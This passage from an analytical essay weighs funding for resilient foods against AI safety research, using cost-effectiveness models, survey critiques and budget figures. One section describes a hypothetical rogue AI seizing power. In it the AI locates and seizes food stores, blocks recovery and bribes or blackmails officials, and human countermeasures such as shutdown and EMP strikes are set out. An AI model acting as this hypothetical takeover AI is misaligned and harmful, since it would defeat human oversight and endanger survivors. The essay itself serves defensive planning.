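Still, the reasoning favors food preparation more than refuges. Shulman and Thornley say that a refuge, a bunker from which a small group could rebuild civilization, does little for people alive today. They suggest governments could pay for refuges if citizens cared enough, since $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Food for a nuclear winter would keep vast numbers of living people from starving, so it could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test without any estimate of *r* or *d*.

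The paper also warns against basing policy on the long-term future alone. If the existence of future generations outweighed everything else, governments would have to impose huge burdens on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

### Layers of protection

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, recommend spreading effort across prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from leading to extinction. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as:

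extinction probability = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. Suppose they are 20, 50 and 10 percent. Multiplied together, they give a 1 percent chance of extinction, and halving any of the three lowers that to half a percent. A cut of five percentage points makes extinction half as likely if it lowers *e* from 10 to 5 percent, but only a tenth less likely if it lowers *g* from 50 to 45 percent. The paper therefore recommends asking which of the three people could halve the most times with a given amount of money.

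A large budget should usually cover all three layers, because the cheapest measures in each one run out. A small budget might be best spent on a single layer. Some layers are also very unlikely to work against a particular risk. Once a large asteroid hits, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids and secure food production.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument needs a correction if a recovered future would be worse than one without the catastrophe. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of never recovering by a tenth, from 10 to 9 percent, saves 0.019 percent of the future's value, while cutting the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth saves 0.029 percent. Prevention saves more because it also avoids the harm that remains after recovery. They partly allow for this harm by noting that one global catastrophe weakens the defenses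 against the next.

Founders Pledge, which runs a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, applies the same three layers to AI in *Building global resilience to AI risks*. It argues that donors have focused on preventing the release of dangerous AI and neglected what happens afterward. It gives four reasons to fund resilience: it is a backup if prevention fails, it helps against several threats at once, few donors support it, and it is probably easier than prevention while companies and countries are racing to build more advanced systems. Founders Pledge granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats.

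The first three reasons apply well to food preparation, which would also help after a volcanic eruption. The fourth is doubtful for a takeover, because existing crisis management deals mostly with storms, accidents and human enemies, and nobody knows how well it would work against a more capable opponent. Jackson (2026) argues on other grounds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy, because it would help the country compete.

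### Preparing for an AI that opposes the survivors

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a threat that deliberately tries to reach everyone, and they point out that such an opponent can anticipate and respond to survival plans. An AI that had taken power could find food reserves from purchase records or satellite images and seize them. It could find seaweed farms and radio stations just as easily.

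A secret refuge might keep a few people alive for a time, but they could not rebuild industry without revealing themselves. Recovery would take decades or longer, and the AI could stop it at any point. Food stores that add two percentage points to the chance of recovery after a nuclear war might therefore add nothing after an AI takeover.

Preparation could still help while the outcome is undecided. Founders Pledge wants to raise the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI could disempower humanity. It suggests better ways to shut down dangerous systems, training officials to resist bribery and blackmail, and keeping AI out of nuclear weapons control. It also suggests closing gaps that a hostile AI might exploit in defenses against nuclear war and pandemics, and offering even a misaligned AI some resources in return for cooperation. Founders Pledge calls this resilience,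 but in the formula these measures lower the probability of a takeover rather than raise the chance of recovery from one.

Preparing for food shortages might reduce an AI's leverage. If an AI threatened to switch off the power grid, a government whose people could eat for six months without power would be under less pressure to give in. If the AI hoped to win by provoking a nuclear war and waiting for the survivors to starve, emergency food would make that plan less attractive. The AI might choose another method, though, so preparation would deter an attack only if the alternatives were harder or riskier.

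Food stores could also reduce the harm to people from shutting down the systems that an AI depends on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue one. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings might shield the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

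Vermeer argues that such an attack makes sense only if it would harm the AI more than it would harm humanity's efforts to survive. Preparing for life without electricity would reduce the harm to those efforts and give people time to find and disconnect infected machines. But these advantages shrink if the AI has shielded robots or backup copies, and Vermeer assumes it can function without human maintainers. He finds none of the three options reliable and concludes that preventing the situation is most important.

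*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more hopeful RAND paper, according to which engineers could design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. If they succeeded, the same safeguards would help against a company or state that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Protected power stations and water systems would also reduce the need for emergency food.

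Even a small reduction in the probability of a takeover could matter, because so much would be at stake. If food preparation lowered that probability from 2 to 1.98 percent, it would save 0.02 percent of the future's value, about half as much as raising the chance of recovery by two percentage points in the earlier example. Nobody has estimated whether the effect would be that large. It could easily be close to zero, because an AI might gain power by persuading, paying or replacing officials even if everyone had plenty to eat.

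## Cost-effectiveness models and surveys comparing food resilience with AI safety

In the most detailed comparison, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) concluded that preparing resilient foods would probably protect more of the long-term future per dollar than extra research on AI safety. Their conclusion depends on a few judgments, including one estimate that differs more than 400-fold between the two versions of their model. The outlook for AI has also changed a great deal since then.

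### The food calculation

Denkenberger and colleagues measure benefits as a share of the value that humanity's long-term future could have. For each kind of catastrophe, preparation saves:

share saved = yearly chance × years of protection × share of the future lost × part of that loss avoided

They subtract a little in case preparation makes war more likely, then divide by the cost. Because every input is uncertain, a computer draws each one at random from a range and repeats the calculation up to 32,000 times. The team did this with two sets of inputs. Denkenberger chose the first set, taking the most speculative numbers from a survey of global catastrophe researchers. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose the second.

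| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale US–Russian nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the future lost after such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Part of that loss avoided by preparing | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden fall of about 10% in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of the future lost after such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Part of that loss avoided by preparing | 30% | 30% |
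| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Cost of plans, research and development | $80 million | $40 million |

In the survey version, a 0.6 percent yearly chance of nuclear war adds up to 12 percent over 20 years. Multiplying that by 42 percent and 30 percent gives a saving of 1.5 percent of the future's value. The smaller food shocks add 2.3 percent. With Sandberg's numbers, the saving is about 0.5 percent for nuclear war and less than 0.01 percent for the smaller shocks.

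The survey version takes its chance of war from a 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues on how a false alarm could lead to a launch. The team lowered that estimate because no such war had happened in the 47 years since the United States adopted its present warning procedures. They left out deliberate attacks and any war involving China, so the chance of a full-scale war could be considerably higher.

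### The AI safety calculation

For AI safety, the team adapted an unpublished model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It estimates the existential risk from AI in two ways. The first multiplies the total existential risk over the next century (16 percent on average) by AI's share of it (26 percent), which gives about 4 percent. The second is a direct guess averaging 8 percent. The team gave the first twice the weight of the second, so the combined estimate is a little over 5 percent.

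The team then estimated the value of one more researcher. It expected about 500 people to be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and guessed that doubling their work would avert 3 percent of the bad outcomes, an average of 0.006 percent for each of the 500 extra researchers. Because returns diminish, the first extra researcher would achieve about 1.4 times the average. That person would also draw others into the field, for a total of 2.3 researchers. One hire therefore removes about 0.02 percent of the AI risk, which is worth 0.001 percent of the future. A whole career costs $6 million, so 500 careers cost $3 billion, the total the team assumed the field would spend.

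### The results

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version: value relative to AI safety | Survey version: confidence that food wins | Sandberg's version: value relative to AI safety | Sandberg's version: confidence that food wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| The average dollar of the whole program | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
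| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 3 times | 93% |

One table in the paper gives the last of these ratios as 4 instead of 3. The confidences for the 100-millionth dollar are 86 and 95 percent in the preprint's abstract, but 84 and 93 percent in the published abstract of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*.

The first dollars look so valuable because the team assumed logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of total spending brings the same benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million would achieve as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. By 2022, the world had spent less than $1 million directly on this kind of preparation.

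The ratios are hard to reconcile with the average inputs. On those averages, $6 million spent on food saves about 0.28 percent of the future in the survey version. That is more than 200 times what one AI safety researcher saves, but the published ratio for the average dollar is only 20. Judging by the published ranges, a ratio of 20 is possible only if the average for AI safety lies above the 95th percentile, so a few extreme draws must account for most of that average. One possible cause is the number of researchers, which the team drew from a bell curve so wide that about one draw in 40 would fall below zero unless they cut the curve off. Dividing by a draw close to zero makes one extra researcher look enormously valuable.

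The confidences are less sensitive to such draws because they measure only how often food resilience is more cost-effective than AI safety. The team also considers them the more robust result. But they reflect only the uncertainty in the chosen inputs. If those inputs are biased, food resilience could come out ahead in 84 percent of the draws and still be the worse choice.

### Eight replies

ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. The model drew directly from the replies, so each person's answer determined about an eighth of the draws. Researchers who thought little of resilient foods may not have bothered to reply. The wording also favored food, as Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents were asked how much a nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and what percentage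 of the harm preparation would mitigate, which presupposes that war does long-term harm and that preparation helps.

The average answer for nuclear war, a 42 percent loss, is high compared with other estimates. The careers organization 80,000 Hours had estimated 30 percent and Sandberg 7 percent, while Toby Ord's figures imply that about 2 percent of full-scale nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes. If a recovered future would be 5 percent worse than one without the war, the recovery formula given earlier puts humanity's chance of recovery at 61 percent for a 42 percent loss and 98 percent for a 7 percent loss. A 61 percent chance seems too low, since even a full-scale war might not cause a worldwide collapse. Respondents may instead have expected survivors to build a much worse world.

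The answer for smaller food shocks is harder to defend. The survey's examples were a war between India and Pakistan and an eruption like the one in 1815 that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. Respondents estimated on average that such an event would reduce humanity's potential by 13 percent, but it is difficult to believe that the 1815 eruption did that much damage. At a probability of 3 percent a year, about three such events would happen each century, and together they would destroy about a third of the future's value.

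This input affected the survey version more than any other. The smaller shocks account for about half of that version's benefits, so without them the ratio for the 100-millionth dollar would fall from 6 to about 3. Sandberg's version hardly depends on the smaller shocks, so it is the better guide on this point.

### Whether a food plan would make war more likely

Leaders who believed that their people could survive a nuclear winter might build more weapons or take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated its size from the 1980s, when warnings of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a war roughly tenfold. Mikhail Gorbachev said the warnings were one reason he cut the Soviet arsenal. Arsenals shrank by about 20 percent during the rest of the Cold War, which the team thinks reduced the potential damage by about 10 percent, since the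 last weapons on a target list do the least harm. By comparing this 10 percent reduction with the tenfold rise in expected deaths, they calculated that moral hazard would cancel about 1 percent of the benefit of food preparation. The survey version uses 4 percent to allow for error. Sandberg used 0.4 percent, because the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

One episode is weak evidence, and it concerns the size of arsenals rather than the willingness to use them. But moral hazard would have to be very large to reverse the result. If preparation avoids 30 percent of the long-term loss from a war, the chance of war would have to rise by 43 percent to cancel the gain. With Sandberg's figure of 20 percent, the chance would have to rise by 25 percent. A president deciding within minutes whether a missile warning is real is unlikely to consider food preparations such as seaweed farms in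 Indonesia. The risk would be greater if a nuclear state prepared food only for its own people and advertised this as a way to survive a war.

### The same comparison for lost industry

In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety with preparing for a long loss of electricity and industry. Instead of the survey, they used a poll from a 2018 conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money or careers. After a presentation, the audience chose one of four ranges for the share of the future that a worldwide loss of industry would destroy. Half chose the top range, 10 to 100 percent, which the team recorded as 30 percent. The average was 16 percent, compared with Sandberg's 7 percent.

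The two versions differ most on how much preparation would help. The audience's answers imply that spending about $30 million would avoid 40 percent of the loss, while Sandberg expected $50 million to avoid about 3 percent. He also put the yearly chance of a worldwide loss of industry at 0.09 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in the other version.

According to the abstract, the confidence that the 30-millionth dollar spent on preparation does more good than AI safety is 88 percent with the poll and 50 percent with Sandberg's inputs. The results section gives the 50 percent for the 50-millionth dollar, because his program costs more. On average, preparation is worth 20 times as much as AI safety with the poll and a twentieth as much with Sandberg's inputs. Sandberg's average is that low despite the 50 percent because, again, AI safety has a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good.

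Later evidence weakens the case for this program. Part of the estimated risk came from solar storms, which the 2024 study of overheating transformers suggests are unlikely to cause such a wide outage. The team's strongest argument is that the first steps are very cheap. They include collecting instructions for making hand tools and giving those instructions to governments and radio operators.

### Outside reviews

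The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, chose the food paper for its first evaluation. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* (david_reinstein, 2023) quotes from the three reports. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, doubted that he would ever again read a paper of such potential importance to global priorities. But he thought it was too early to move money away from AI safety based on this paper alone. He wanted the team to compare their program with doing nothing, since high food prices would push companies toward resilient foods anyway.

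Denkenberger and colleagues argue that the companies making gas-fed protein and wood sugar do not plan for global catastrophes, so nobody would prepare to convert their factories without extra funding. This is plausible for emergency plans but less convincing for the technology itself, because fish farms already buy the protein. The survey asked how much $100 million of preparation would help, but not what industry would have developed on its own over the next 20 years.

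Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgment, asked how the team knew their model's structure was sound, since they had tested different inputs but not different structures. She also doubted that the data sets were compatible. The political scientist Scott Janzwood asked for more detail on which uncertainties research could reduce, such as the effects of resilient foods on public health. The team replied that the evaluations were constructive and agreed that the choice of discount rate deserved further work.

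Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* (2022) gives an outside estimate of the cost-effectiveness of one part of the program, pilot projects costing $10 million to $100 million. A researcher without a science background spent 15 to 20 hours on it, including some time after hearing from ALLFED staff. The estimate is about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk, with a 70 percent range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. ALLFED's own estimates are about 100 times as favorable.

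Most of that hundredfold gap comes from different estimates of how much is at stake. In the survey version, nuclear war threatens about 5 percent of the future's value over 20 years. Rethink Priorities puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.18 percent for the whole century, but this narrower measure excludes futures that are merely worse. Rethink Priorities also expects less benefit from preparation. The middle values of its ranges imply that pilots would remove about 7 percent of the risk, compared with 30 percent in the survey version.

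A cost of $260 million per 0.01 percentage points is equivalent to $2.6 million for removing a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The food paper's middle estimate for AI safety is almost the same, about $2.5 million, according to an ALLFED commenter who worked on the calculations. The commenter gave this figure in *Introducing Impact List*, a 2026 discussion of a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do, but conceded that outside analyses put ALLFED and AI safety closer to equal in cost-effectiveness. The website puts AI safety at $1.2 million. It also assumes that a typical donation to a resilient-food organization does a third as much as the pilots, which would make food about six times as expensive. The commenter objects that small pilots, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions, are cheaper and could have a similar effect.

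A commenter on the *Speedrun* estimate calculates that protecting a country's food supply would, on average, harm the long-term future in 59 of 145 countries. The commenter reasons that countries with poor social and economic scores would end up with more influence, but is very unsure that this would be bad. A country's present scores are weak evidence of how its survivors would behave decades later, and the calculation gives no weight to the people who would otherwise starve.

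### AI-triggered war

Denkenberger and colleagues model nuclear war and AI catastrophe separately. Their AI model treats every catastrophe as extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which rules out recovery. Their food model estimates the chance of nuclear war from decades in which AI had no part in missile warning. Neither total therefore includes a nuclear war that AI helped to start and that left survivors free to rebuild. They told the Unjournal that they expect nuclear risk and advanced AI to interact in "a myriad of ways".

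Counting such wars would raise the estimated benefits of both food resilience and AI safety. If AI added 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of war, the benefit of preparing for war in the survey version would rise by half. But safety work that kept AI out of missile warning would also be credited with preventing those wars, a benefit the AI calculation leaves out. The comparison could shift in favor of either cause, depending on how cheaply governments could remove the added risk.

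A war could also delay advanced AI or change who builds it. The team mentions this possibility but does not model it.

### If advanced AI arrives soon

The food paper notes that advanced AI would make preparing for failed harvests useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive them. Yet its inputs assume that the preparation stays useful for an average of 20 or 75 years. Many forecasters now expect AI that advanced much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

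If AI made the preparation obsolete or useless after five years, its value would fall to a quarter in the survey version and a fifteenth in Sandberg's. The ratios for the 100-millionth dollar would drop from 6 and 3 to about 1.5 and 0.2. The confidences would fall to roughly 70 and 60 percent, assuming each cause's value follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with the published spread. If the preparation lasted only two years, the ratios would be 0.6 and 0.08.

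Other inputs have changed too. The next table adds one change at a time. The values for AI risk, safety spending and food catastrophes are illustrative.

| Assumptions (each row includes those above) | Survey version: ratio and confidence | Sandberg's version: ratio and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As published, 100-millionth dollar | 6; 84% | 3; 93% |
| Preparation useful for only 5 years | 1.5; 70% | 0.2; 60% |
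| Existential risk from AI is 20%, not 5% | 0.4; 50% | 0.05; 35% |
| AI safety receives $15 billion in total, not $3 billion | 2; 75% | 0.3; 65% |
| War and other food catastrophes are twice as likely | 4; 80% | 0.5; 75% |

Higher spending on AI safety makes food resilience more cost-effective by comparison because, with logarithmic returns, the 15-billionth dollar spent on AI safety achieves a fifth as much as the 3-billionth. When the team wrote, donors had pledged over $1 billion to AI safety and were spending about $10 million a year. The ALLFED commenter in *Introducing Impact List* thinks the eventual total will be far above $3 billion, especially if it includes the pay and stock options of safety staff at AI companies. The commenter also argues that AI and the war in Ukraine have raised nuclear risk, and concludes that the comparison has not changed much since 2021. The table shows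 that this conclusion could be right only if the increases in spending and war risk are large enough to offset a shorter period of usefulness and a higher risk from AI.

Five years may also be the wrong period. An AI system that outperformed every food scientist would still need time to build factories, and a war could break out in the meantime. The danger might be concentrated in those years if governments feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. In the survey version, five years of protection would be worth as much as 20 years if the yearly chance of each food catastrophe were four times as high. In Sandberg's version, the yearly chance would have to be 15 times as high, or 7.5 percent for nuclear war.

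Short timelines also affect the value of AI safety. A researcher hired today might have five years to influence dangerous systems instead of a whole career, but employing them for five years would cost less. The 2022 calculation cannot show which effect is larger.

### What to buy first

| Measure | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Government response plans | $1 million to $30 million |
| Backup shortwave radio network | $5 million |
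| Research on resilient foods | $10 million to $100 million |
| Development and pilot projects | $10 million to $100 million |
| Training people in advance | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| One extra month of grain for everyone | about $38 billion, before storage |
| Protecting power grids from solar storms and electromagnetic pulses | $20 billion for the United States; about $100 billion worldwide |

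The cost figures for plans, research, development and training come from ALLFED, as reported by Rethink Priorities. Those for radio and grids come from Denkenberger and colleagues. The grain figure assumes 2,100 kcal per person per day for 8.3 billion people, at a price of $250 a tonne.

Plans should come first, because they are cheap and useful as soon as officials know them. A plan can specify who may ration grain, when farmers must stop feeding it to animals, how much diesel to keep for farms, and which trading partners will keep exporting. Most of these decisions would also help after a loss of electricity. The radio network described earlier could follow at little cost. Some of the funding could come from other budgets. Jackson argues for resilience to AI accidents that cost millions or billions of dollars but fall far short of a national catastrophe, and backup communications would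 help in those accidents too.

Small trials are the next priority, especially those that test the most important assumptions, such as whether potatoes and wheat yield well in cold, dim conditions. Quick projects are more useful when the timeline is short. If preparation will be useful for only five years, a three-year trial leaves only two to use the result.

The update weakens the case for funding these first steps less than it weakens the case for the whole program. If total spending on resilient foods had reached $10 million, the next dollar would be worth about 40 times as much as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version and 10 times as much in Sandberg's. With a five-year limit, these ratios fall to about 10 and 0.7, not counting the other changes in the table above.

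Richards estimates that even $100 million would not pay for one full-size plant for gas-fed protein. The program would have to rely on plans, designs and small pilots, and it seems optimistic to expect those to prevent 20 to 30 percent of the long-term loss from nuclear war. Countries with plenty of natural gas might build a plant commercially and sell the protein as animal feed until an emergency.

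Grain reserves cost far more but help in both kinds of catastrophe. Governments could recover much of the purchase price by selling old grain as they replace it. Denkenberger and colleagues reject storing five to ten years of food, partly because buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished. Buying an extra month or two of food after good harvests would do much less harm.

Some governments have begun to do this on a small scale. Reuters reported in 2024 that Norway planned to store 82,500 tonnes of grain by the end of the decade. That is about 15 kilograms per person, or less than a month's food if people ate nothing else. It would help with a trade disruption, but not with several failed harvests. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires officials to assess the worst threats and plan for people's basic needs, but this requirement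 does not itself fund seed, pilot projects or grain.

Grid protection is too expensive for a food charity and would take years to install. Utilities and defense ministries have their own reasons to pay for it, since it would prevent some outages. Protection against cyberattacks would cost extra.

Most public money in this area goes to preventing war. The US government budgeted about $2 billion for nuclear nonproliferation in 2021, while ALLFED had to halve its budget in 2025. The money for food resilience need not come from AI safety. Humanitarian aid, for example, came to about $30 billion a year when Denkenberger and colleagues wrote, so a third of 1 percent of one year's aid would have paid for the whole $100 million program. One earlier study estimated that preparing for a 10 percent fall in food production would save lives at $0.20 to $400 each, compared with $900 to $7,000 for the global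 health programs that GiveWell assesses. A separate evaluation by the research group CEARCH covered only part of ALLFED's work, and the ALLFED commenter converts its result to about $170 per life saved.
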